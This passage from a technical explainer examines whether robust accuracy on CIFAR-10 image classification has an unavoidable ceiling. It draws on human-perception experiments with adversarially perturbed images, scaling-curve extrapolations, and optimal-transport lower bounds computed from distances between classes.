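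Perturbations made with the ordinary network barely affected people's answers at any ℓ2 length up to 30. Perturbations of length 30 made with the robust network trained at a budget of 3 moved about 90% of answers away from the original class. Random guessing among nine classes would be wrong 89% of the time, so people could no longer identify what the photograph had shown much better than chance.

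In a second experiment, the team chose a wrong class in advance and perturbed each image towards it. At the same budget, people reported the chosen class about 60% of the time, against a chance rate of 11%, so the attack had done more than destroy the pictures. When the team instead blended each photograph with one from the target class, within the same budget, people's answers stayed at the baseline. Showing the images for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

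Applying these results to the standard CIFAR-10 test requires some conversion. A change of 8/255 to every value of a 224-by-224 image has an ℓ2 length of about 12.2. A budget of 30 is roughly two and a half times as large, or about 20 levels per value if spread evenly. The targeted attack first exceeded a 10% effect on people's answers at a length of about 9, which is below 12.2. But an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its changes where they have the most effect, changing some values by more than the 8 levels an ℓ∞ attack is allowed. Gaziv and colleagues also found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen class, and the Livermore network had that kind of training.

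Even so, the difference between the ordinary and robust networks is hard to explain except by the features they use, because the photographs, network design and budget were the same. More adversarial training did not always increase the effect on people, since the network trained at a budget of 10 disrupted their answers less than the one trained at 3. The perturbation had to be about twice as large for people to make errors as often as a second robust network, so a picture can fool a robust network with a perturbation much too small to fool a person.

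Later work extended these findings from people's answers to brain activity. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which images designed with adversarially trained networks altered responses in the visual cortex of non-human primates, in one case more strongly than images designed with ordinary networks. They caution that such effects require only a partial match between networks and brains. In their own tests, robust networks still disagreed with people about many images.

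There is much less evidence at exactly 8/255. The main source is the Livermore study, in which 727 attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer showed their class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) adds an observation from a different kind of classifier. A multi-resolution self-ensemble takes several resized copies of an image and combines the answers from many layers of one network. Fort, who helped to invent this defence, wrote the note to show that a reported attack on it had exceeded the perturbation limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round added up to 8/255 to the previous result, so the total could reach 160/255.

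Some of Fort's attacks still succeeded when he kept them within 8/255 of the original image, and he noticed that the resulting images often looked like the wrong class to people too. He showed two of them to a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university, in November 2024. The classifier had changed its answer from "house" to "road" for one and from "sea" to "mountain" for the other, and by his account the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the new answers.

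This is an informal observation. Fort chose the two images, did not report a count of the answers, and gave the audience a limited set of classes to choose from, which Dujmović and colleagues found could inflate agreement. The observation fits the pattern in the controlled experiments and shows that the effect is possible outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, but it can't be used to estimate how often the effect occurs.

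### Noticing a perturbation and seeing another class

Whether people can see an attack is a separate question from whether it has gone too far, though researchers often describe allowed perturbations as imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds, at 224 by 224 pixels, and asked only whether somebody had altered each image. Each person judged 50 images, ten photographs in five versions: the original and attacks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels.

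People spotted more than 80% of the perturbations at 8 levels and a majority at 4, but almost always missed the smallest ones. They can't have been calling every image altered, or they would have marked those as altered too. So at this image size, a perturbation at the standard budget of 8/255 is usually visible.

The survey had no question about what the birds were, so we can't tell from it whether any of them had changed class. The experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that few had, since people could still name the objects in most photographs after changes of 16 levels. The comparison is rough because the images and attacks were different, but it shows why we can't treat a detection rate of 80% as the rate of invalid images.

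A person who confidently sees a dog in a blurry CIFAR-10 picture may not notice that anything is wrong with it, even though the original showed a horse. A perturbation that changes the class may be harder to notice than one that fails to, because the result looks like an ordinary photograph of something else.

### Images that change for people but not for the classifier

All of these experiments began with perturbations that somebody had chosen for their effect on a network. Tramèr and colleagues worked the other way round. In what they call an invariance attack, the aim is to find an image within the budget that people label differently while the classifier keeps its original answer. If $O(x)$ is the label that people give to an image $x$, the attack looks for an $x^*$ that satisfies

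$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

and still shows a recognizable class.

They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. For each test digit, a program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits, picked the one closest to the test digit, and used it to guide changes to the test digit within the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a digit other than the original.

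| How the team made the images | ℓ∞ budget (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The gap in the last two rows shows how much the program missed. A low success rate for an automated search is therefore weak evidence that the ball contains no images of another class.

The team then tested a network with a mathematical proof of robustness. For 87% of the test digits, the proof guaranteed that no perturbation of up to 0.4 could make the network give an answer other than the label. On the 100 images the program had made within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, an excellent score on a standard benchmark. But it agreed with the people who had looked at those images only 63% of the time. On the images made by hand, it agreed with them 12%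 of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the perturbation had really changed the digit and made that label wrong.

Robust networks agreed with people less often than an ordinary one. On the program's successful images at a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network with adversarial training at that budget never did. Across a series of adversarially trained networks, agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem without removing it.

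Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single perturbation budget works for every image, because the smallest perturbation that changes the class people see varies from image to image. Suppose that it is 6/255 for a blurry horse and 40/255 for a sharply outlined ship. A network that resists every change of up to 8/255 must still label the first image "horse" after a change that makes people see a dog. Lowering the budget to 5/255 solves that problem, but the network could still misclassify the ship after a change of 20/255, when people still see a ship.

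One could give every image its own budget, or replace the ℓ∞ norm with a distance that matches people's judgements. The team proved that constructing a perfect such distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

The MNIST percentages don't carry over to CIFAR-10, because an MNIST budget of 0.4 is almost 13 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and digits are much simpler than photographs. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cited evidence that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people and that changes of 32/255 could move an image from one class to another. In 2020, they expected the conflict to reach natural images only once networks became much more robust. The Livermore images suggest that it already occurs at 8/255 for some CIFAR-10 photographs.

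On those photographs, the benchmark rewards a network for being too insensitive, because the network has to answer "horse" to score a point on a horse that now looks like a dog. The same may be true of some of the 7,371 images that the Livermore network got right. AutoAttack searches each ball for a picture that changes the network's answer, so it would not report a picture that changed only people's answers.

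## The floor predicted by scaling curves

Researchers can also estimate a limit on robust accuracy without testing people. They train networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, fit a curve to the results, and work out where it levels off. Bartoldson and colleagues did this before their human study and found a limit near 90%, which the human accuracy of 90.46% seemed to confirm.

### Fitting a curve to training runs

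The team adapted a formula from research on language models:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $L$ is a trained network's loss on the test images, $N$ is the network's number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of images it trained on. The other five letters are constants, which the team fitted to its training runs. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few images. With the fitted exponents, doubling $N$ or $D$ reduces the corresponding term by about 15%. $E$ is the loss that would remain if $N$ and $D$ both grew without bound.

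CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the team trained on synthetic ones. It made seven datasets with three image generators and measured their quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the means and covariances of the features that a standard network computes from the real and synthetic images. A lower FID means a closer match, and an FID of 0 means that these statistics are identical. The seven datasets had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65.

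On these datasets, the team trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common type of convolutional network, with 6 to 316 million parameters. Nearly all the runs used between 5 and 100 million images, and the networks saw almost every image only once. The team attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD, which takes much less compute than AutoAttack and gives accuracies about one percentage point higher.

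Better synthetic images lowered the loss, so the formula needed a term for quality. In one version, which can be called the multiplicative fit, FID multiplies two of the constants:

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The team fitted the basic constants to 40 runs on the best dataset, and the two exponents on $(1+\text{FID})$ to runs on three others. The formula also predicted the losses on two datasets that the team had held back. It fitted poorly when the team included the worst dataset, however, so they tried a more complicated version on all seven. In this additive fit, poor quality adds to the loss:

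$$L=\frac{6.0}{N^{0.24}}+\left(\frac{7000}{D}+(0.007\,\text{FID})^{0.6/0.22}\right)^{0.22}+0.52+0.04\log(1+\text{FID})$$

At an FID of 0, both versions reduce to the original formula, with $E$ equal to 0.48 in the multiplicative fit and 0.52 in the additive fit.

### From loss to accuracy

To turn a predicted loss into an accuracy, the team fitted a straight line to the results from the best dataset:

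$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

The line matched those results closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). For an $E$ of 0.48, it gives 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 = 0.898, or 89.8%. The same calculation for the other fits gives lower limits.

| Fit | FID of the training images | Loss in the limit | Accuracy in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 0 | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Multiplicative, with no runs left out | 0 | 0.49 | 89.0% |
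| Additive | 0 | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| Multiplicative | 1.76 | 0.56 | 83.8% |
| Additive | 1.76 | 0.62 | about 79% |

The second row includes small networks trained on large datasets, which the team had excluded because the networks were too small to make full use of the data. In the last row, the FID term inside the brackets contributes about 0.07 of the loss, which adding more images cannot remove.

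Only the first row is within one percentage point of the human estimate. The additive fit is 3.7 points below the human estimate and implies a robust error of 13.2%, compared with 9.5% for people. Bartoldson and colleagues published both values of $E$ and described the fits' conclusions as similar, but they used only the multiplicative fit to compare the limit with human performance. The comparison also mixes two attacks, since the curves describe accuracy under PGD and people saw images from AutoAttack. Subtracting a point because AutoAttack is stronger lowers the two limits to about 88.8% and 85.8%.

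The 90% figure also assumes training images better than any available. The fits reach it only when their quality terms are extended to an FID of 0, and no run used a dataset with an FID below 1.65. With images about as good as the best available ones, the fits level off at about 84% and 79%.

For the largest network and 100 million of the best images, the multiplicative fit gives a loss of 0.73, which corresponds to 71% accuracy on the straight line. The results behind the line therefore end at about 0.73, and the team also had to extend it to a loss of 0.48 to get 90% accuracy. The line must bend somewhere, because it reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at a loss of zero.

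### What the limit applies to

If the multiplicative fit is exactly right and WideResNets trained this way would approach 89.8% accuracy, their robust error would approach 10.2% under PGD, or perhaps 11% under AutoAttack. Robust Bayes error could not be higher than the robust error these networks reached, but it could be much lower, because a different kind of classifier might do better. The curve therefore estimates an upper bound on the irreducible error. A curve fitted to one family of networks can't establish a floor, because it doesn't show that no other classifier could do better.

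The loss itself is also specific to the training method. The team used TRADES, which for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$L=-\ln p_y(x)+5\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the ten classes, and $p_y(x)$ is the probability it assigns to the correct class. The first term depends only on the clean image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the attack moves the probabilities, whether or not the predicted class changes.

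A network can have a loss near $E$ without making any mistakes. Suppose that it gives the correct class a probability of 70% on every clean image and 60% on every attacked one, with the rest on one other class. It classifies every image correctly, but its loss is 0.357 for the clean images plus 5 × 0.0216 for the attack. The total is 0.465, just below the 0.48 that the multiplicative fit treats as the limit. These probabilities are plausible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that robust networks have a confidence of 60 to 70% on the CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly. The networks in the Livermore study did make mistakes, and their loss and accuracy were regularly related. But inferring an error of 10% from a loss of 0.48 assumes that this relationship continues, and a network with different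 confidence levels might not follow it.

The predicted floor also depends on the team's choice to include $E$ in the formula. They fitted another curve without it, a power law through the lowest loss that any network had reached at each amount of training compute. For the dataset with an FID of 1.76, this curve predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, while the multiplicative fit predicts 0.61 and can never go below 0.56. A power law without a floor can't hold forever, since it would eventually take the loss toward zero. But the training runs end long before the two curves separate clearly, so they are weak evidence about which one is closer to the truth.

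The curves were accurate over shorter extrapolations. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, which took about six times as much compute as the largest run behind the multiplicative fit. The fit predicts an accuracy between 73% and 74% for a network and dataset of that size. The match makes the fit look slightly better than it is, because the network also trained on some real CIFAR-10 photographs and was evaluated against the stronger attack. The result is still good evidence that the formula can guide the next few training runs, but the claim about a limit requires the formula to hold for networks and datasets thousands of times larger.

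Bartoldson and colleagues knew that $E$ might reflect a flaw in their curves, and they used the human study to address this concern. They reasoned that if people also fail on about 10% of the attacked images, the limit is probably real and comes from invalid images. The study supports part of this reasoning, since the 727 invalid images make it unlikely that any classifier could reach 100% accuracy on this benchmark.

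The comparison with human performance gives much less support to the figure of 90%. The limit describes a hypothetical network with near-perfect data and unlimited size. An attack on that network would produce different images from the ones people saw, so nobody can check whether the network would fail on the same images as people did. The two error rates of about 10% could easily agree by coincidence, particularly since the additive fit gives 13%.

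Some evidence also suggests that today's networks have a fault of their own. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a single class varied in only 10 to 20. If a network classifies such a wide range of images as cats, some of them will probably lie close to any photograph of a dog, and an attack can find them.

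Across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as this number of dimensions fell, and even the most robust networks were still far above the figure for real photographs. This suggests that some of the remaining robust error comes from what networks learn, and that a training method that corrected this could do better than the scaling curve predicts. But the evidence is a correlation, and the 90% threshold is well above the confidence that robust networks usually have in real images, so the measurement may describe unusual parts of what they have learned. It also doesn't show how much of the error such a method would remove.

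### The cost of getting there

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, their method would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to match people. They calculated that this would take 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time about 3,000 years. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate is several hundred million times higher.

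The reason is that the exponents are small. The team found that training takes about $7822\,ND$ operations. If one divides a compute budget between $N$ and $D$ in the best way, the removable part of the loss falls in proportion to

$$(\text{operations})^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}=(\text{operations})^{-0.117}$$

Halving it therefore takes about 365 times as much compute each time. At $10^{30}$ operations, the best network for sorting tiny pictures into ten classes would have around 3 trillion parameters and would train on 45 trillion images.

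Taken literally, the published constants give 88.7% at $10^{30}$ operations and level off at 89.8%, below the human estimate of 90.46%. The $10^{30}$ figure is better read as the compute needed to get within about a point of the limit. It also depends heavily on the choice of curve. The power law without $E$ reaches 88.3% at $10^{25}$ operations, a hundred thousand times fewer, with images of the quality already available. On all the curves, small gains need large increases in compute, and this conclusion is much safer than any particular figure for the compute required.

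### Other networks and other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion about compute from 320 CIFAR-10 networks. They grouped the networks by training compute, took the best from each group, and fitted

$$\text{accuracy}=C\times(\text{operations})^{\alpha}$$

with an $\alpha$ of 0.01. Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. The fit was looser than the Livermore team's line, with an $R^2$ of 0.76, and the formula has no limit in it. Taken literally, it would carry their best network, at 60.14%, past 100% after about 22 more tenfold increases. The study therefore supports the claim that scaling is inefficient but has no bearing on where robust accuracy would stop. The two studies also share an author, so they aren't fully independent.

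Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published network that had scored 63.58%. They used the same design and settings and checked their code carefully, but got 59.92%. This 3.7-point gap, which came from implementation details, is larger than the 3 points between the multiplicative and additive limits, so any fitted limit is unlikely to be accurate to within a point or two.

Changing the architecture has since produced a better network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Their largest reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.3 points above the Livermore network. Both networks were trained on about 500 million images, although many of the transformer's were repeats.

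| Transformer | Passes of 50,000 images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Larger | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| Larger | 10,000 | 74.97% |

The result shows that the constants for WideResNets don't apply to every network. It is consistent with the predicted limits, since 74.97% is below all of them. Five times as much training raised the larger transformer's accuracy by 2.8 points, and the multiplicative fit predicts about 2.5 points for a WideResNet of similar size. This small amount of evidence suggests that transformers start from a higher accuracy than WideResNets but improve at about the same rate. The higher start may not be due entirely to architecture, because Wu and colleagues also changed the optimizer, the weight on the attacked part of TRADES and the mix of real and synthetic images. They found that the new optimizer made almost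 no difference to a WideResNet.

Larger jumps have occurred on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large transformer trained on web-scale data beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 percentage points. A curve fitted to the earlier ImageNet networks might have badly underestimated the achievable accuracy. But ImageNet had more room for improvement and far more relevant data on the web, so a similar jump on CIFAR-10 seems less likely.

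*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in data, and about 13 points less often for each tenfold increase in model size. The attacks included coloured masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change. Six people named the objects correctly more than 93% of the time even under the heaviest version of one mask. The slopes can't be compared with those for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they show that scaling can bring steady gains against attacks that leave the object recognizable.

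The Livermore group has moved on to other methods. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe CIFAR-10 robustness as still unsolved and cite the earlier study as evidence that scaling up existing adversarial training is highly inefficient. They gave models that handle both images and text more compute per answer, for example by having them reason at greater length. This made the models harder to attack, but mainly when adversarial training had already made them fairly robust. The scaling formula includes only the size of the network and its training data, so it can't be used to predict the effect of extra compute per answer. McDonald and colleagues did not test this approach on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

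## The floor computed from distances between images of different classes

Unlike a scaling curve, distances between images can give a limit that applies to every classifier. As in the one-pixel example, no classifier can be right on both a cat and a dog if an attacker can turn them into the same picture. An attacker can do this whenever the two images are at most twice the perturbation budget apart, because the picture halfway between them is then within the budget of both.

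Researchers have computed how much error such overlaps make unavoidable. It appears to be zero for the images in CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, but it could be well above zero for the wider population of photographs the dataset was drawn from.

### Pairing images whose balls overlap

Suppose that each image is a single number. Images of class A are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, images of class B are spread uniformly from 1.1 to 2.1, and the two classes are equally common. Without an attack, a classifier that answers "A" below 1.05 and "B" above it makes no mistakes. Its error is still zero at a budget of 0.05, because an attacker can raise an A image to at most 1.05 and can't lower a B image below 1.05.

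At a budget of 0.1, some error is unavoidable. To prove this, pair each A between 0.9 and 1 with the B that lies exactly 0.2 above it. The pair 0.93 and 1.13, for example, can both move to 1.03, so any classifier fails on at least one of them. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if some allowed change to $x$ produces a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Then $e(x)+e(x+0.2)$ is at least 1 for every pair, so

$$\text{robust error}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\int_{0.9}^{1}\big[e(x)+e(x+0.2)\big]\,dx\;\ge\;\tfrac12\times 0.1=5\%$$

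The classifier with its boundary at 1.05 has a robust error of exactly 5%, so the floor cannot be higher than that. For any budget $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.55, the same argument gives a floor of $\varepsilon-0.05$.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that pairing gives the exact floor for any two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here, it pairs all the images of one class with all the images of the other. A pair costs nothing if the two balls meet and 1 if they don't. If $C$ is the lowest average cost that any pairing can achieve, then

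$$\text{lowest robust error}=\frac{1-C}{2}$$

In the example, 10% of each class can form free pairs, so $C$ is 0.9 and the formula gives 5% again. The harder half of the proof shows that there is always a classifier that reaches the formula's value.

For a finite set of images, computing the floor is a matching problem. With 2,000 images from each of two classes, a program fills in a 2,000-by-2,000 table of distances and marks every pair at most twice the perturbation budget apart. It then finds the largest set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice. If that set has 100 pairs, every classifier must fail on at least 100 of the 4,000 images, or 2.5%.

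### Ten classes instead of two

In CIFAR-10, a single picture might lie in the balls of images from three or more classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) handles this with a conflict hypergraph, which can join larger groups of points as well as pairs. Each point is an image, and a hyperedge joins images from different classes if at least one picture lies in all of their balls.

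The classifier in this calculation gives each class a probability and may answer at random in those proportions. Let $q_v$ be the probability it gives to the correct class of image $v$ after the worst allowed change, and let $p_v$ be that image's share of the dataset. The lowest possible robust error $L^*$ satisfies

$$1-L^*=\max_{q}\sum_v p_v q_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge 0\;\text{ and }\;\sum_{v\in e}q_v\le 1\;\text{ for every hyperedge } e$$

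The constraint holds because an attacker can turn every image in a hyperedge into the same picture, and the classifier's probabilities for that picture add up to 1. Dai and colleagues prove the converse, that any set of values that meets the constraints is achieved by some classifier, so the answer is exact. Because the formula only adds multiples of the unknowns, it is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

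Take three equally common images, each from a different class. Suppose that every two of their balls meet, but no picture lies in all three. The attacker can turn each image into one of two shared pictures, choosing at random. Each shared picture is then equally likely to have come from either of two images, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. A classifier that divides its probability equally between the two possible classes achieves this, and the lowest loss is 1/2. If one picture lies in all three balls, the attacker turns every image into that picture. The classifier can then be right only a third of the time, and the lowest loss is 2/3. (The general formula that Dai and colleagues print for these two situations as the loss is really the accuracy.)

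Whether three balls that overlap in pairs also share a common image depends on the norm. If three images are all an ℓ2 distance of 10 apart, their balls overlap only in pairs at budgets from 5 to about 5.77, and all three share an image at larger budgets. In the ℓ∞ norm, balls that overlap in pairs always share an image, because each ball allows every pixel its own range of values, and three ranges that overlap in pairs have a value in common.

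The loss of 1/2 also requires a classifier that answers at random. A classifier with fixed answers can resist every attack on only one of the three images, so its robust error is 2/3. RobustBench doesn't accept classifiers that answer at random, so the linear program may give too low a floor for the networks RobustBench ranks. With only two classes, answering at random has no advantage.

The full ten-class problem has far too many hyperedges to solve. Dai and colleagues instead computed values on either side of the answer:

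- They left out the larger hyperedges. This removes constraints, so the computed error can be too low but never too high. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with groups of up to three. With groups of up to four, it hadn't finished after a day.
- They solved each two-class problem separately and combined the results. This amounts to telling the classifier that the answer is one of two classes, and the resulting bound is much too low.
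- For an upper limit, they estimated how many images one can select without any two of their balls meeting. Some classifier is right on all the selected images, so the floor can't be higher than the share left out.

At small budgets, the upper limit is almost equal to the lower bound computed from pairs alone. At a budget of 3, the CIFAR-10 training images form about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including these groups did not change the lower bound.

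### The budgets at which the floor rises above zero

These calculations mostly use ℓ2 attacks, for which the standard CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) found no unavoidable loss for 5,000 training images of cats and 5,000 of horses up to a budget of about 4.0, eight times the standard. For handwritten threes and sevens from MNIST, the corresponding budget was about 3.0.

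With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues report a floor of zero at a budget of 2.0. The floor must be above zero at 3.0, because millions of images from different classes overlap at that budget, and every such overlap reduces the achievable accuracy. But the average distance to the nearest image of a different class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, so the balls of typical images only start to overlap with those of another class at budgets of roughly 4 to 5.5.

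At a budget of 4, birds and deer have the highest floor of any pair of classes, followed by pairs that include frogs. A person would be more likely to confuse cats with dogs, but distance in pixel values depends heavily on backgrounds and overall brightness, which may have little to do with the object in the picture.

Trained networks fail at much smaller budgets than these. When Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal trained networks to tell cats from horses, adversarial training stopped working above a budget of 1.5. Dai and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 images each of airplanes, birds and ships, then attacked those same images. At a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero, the network still misclassified about 60% of them, compared with 67% for random guessing. Because the network had trained on these images, the failure can't be explained by unfamiliar photographs.

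Dai and colleagues tried two remedies. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget they tested, 1.0. Removing the images that even the best classifier would get wrong raised the error from 57% to 64% at a budget of 3.

Part of the gap arises because training minimizes a loss such as cross-entropy, not the number of errors. Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) computed the lowest possible cross-entropy to see whether this explained the whole gap. It did not, since networks also missed that minimum, though by less. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the lowest possible loss at a budget of 5 was 0.401, and ordinary adversarial training reached 0.451. Training on the ideal classifier's probabilities instead of plain labels lowered the loss to 0.419, so better training targets can close some of the gap.

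### Class separation at the standard budget

At the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, two images can become the same picture only if no pixel value differs between them by more than 16/255, or about 0.063. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from every training image to the nearest training image of another class in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes made from a subset of ImageNet).

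| Dataset | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between classes | Budget at which the closest pair meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are more than three times as far apart as the largest distance at which the standard attack could merge them. Merging them would take a budget of about 27/255. Test images are no closer to training images of other classes; the smallest such distance is 0.220.

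The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few identical images with different labels, such as an animal labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. A classifier must get one copy wrong even without an attack, so these duplicates would make the floor slightly positive at every budget, purely because of labelling mistakes. In SVHN, the team removed only three of 73,257 images.

If images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can resist every change of size up to $r$ by choosing the class of the closest image. A changed image is at most $r$ from its original position, so it is still at least $r$ from every image of any other class. For a finite dataset, this classifier can store the labeled images and look up the nearest one.

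To check whether a neural network could do the same, Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet on the CIFAR-10 test images. It classified 99.99% of them correctly under attack at the standard budget. Their usual attack, PGD with ten steps, is weaker than AutoAttack, so the true accuracy may be a little lower. The experiment still shows that the architecture isn't what keeps robust accuracy near 75%. A network can learn to return the original label almost everywhere in these 10,000 balls, presumably even for pictures in which people no longer see the original class.

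But this network had been given the correct labels for the images it was tested on. A robust classifier for a known set of images always exists if the balls don't overlap, but finding one that also works on new photographs is much harder. Two other studies suggest that the distance between classes is a poor guide to how well networks do on new images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes variants of MNIST that have the same distance between classes but on which networks reached different robust accuracies. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that networks did best on CIFAR-10 when the perturbations in training were less than a fifth of the size that the distance between classes would suggest.

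### Why a sample can hide an overlap

Robust Bayes error is defined over the whole population of images, and a bound computed from a sample tends to be too low. In the one-dimensional example, the floor at a budget of 0.1 is 5%. Two images can conflict only if one is an A above 0.9 and the other is a B below 1.2. A sample of five images from each class contains both kinds only 17% of the time, so the computed floor is zero in at least 83% of such samples.

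This bias always has the same direction, because the bound from a sample is, on average, no higher than the population's floor. The best classifier for the population has an average error on random samples equal to that floor. The best classifier for a particular sample does at least as well on that sample, because it is chosen to minimize error there.

Larger samples should bring the bound closer to the true value. Dai and colleagues computed the bound for the handwritten digits 1, 4 and 7, first with 1,000 images of each and then with the full training set, which has about 6,000 of each.

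| ℓ2 budget | Floor with 1,000 images per digit | Floor with the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3.0 | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% |

The bound was still rising at six times the sample size. CIFAR-10 images are harder to sample well than MNIST digits because they have 3,072 values each instead of 784.

An example shows how large the error can be. In their 2019 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues derived the exact floor for two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 values averages +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. The best classifier adds up all the values and checks whether the sum is positive. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. With no attack, the lowest error is

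$$Q\big(0.05\sqrt{3072}\big)=Q(2.77)\approx 0.3\%$$

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 can shift every value towards the other class, which leaves an average of only 0.02. The lowest robust error is then

$$Q\big(0.02\sqrt{3072}\big)=Q(1.11)\approx 13\%$$

A researcher who computed the floor from a sample of these images would get zero. Two images would conflict only if they agreed to within 0.06 on all 3,072 values, which the noise makes practically impossible. Even pairs that agreed to within 2 on every value would be so rare that the computed floor would stay at zero for budgets up to 1, more than 30 times the budget at which the true floor is 13%. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the floor computed from samples of Gaussian data with the exact one and found that the difference grew with the number of dimensions.

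Pixels in a photograph are not independent noise, so the 13% can't be used to estimate the floor for CIFAR-10. But the example shows that robust Bayes error can be substantial even when sampled images are far apart.

A control experiment by Yang and colleagues, which gave the images random labels and measured the distances again, shows the same weakness on CIFAR-10 itself. The closest two training images with different random labels were 0.125 apart, about twice the 0.063 at which their balls would meet. A classifier that is perfectly robust on the training set therefore exists even when the labels are unrelated to the images. On new images with random labels, every classifier would be wrong 90% of the time.

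Yang and colleagues ran this experiment to show that real classes are further apart than random groups. The closest two images with different labels were further apart with the real labels (0.212) than with random ones (0.125), but the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changed (0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones). Most of the separation therefore comes from how thinly 50,000 images fill a space of 3,072 dimensions, and very little comes from the classes.

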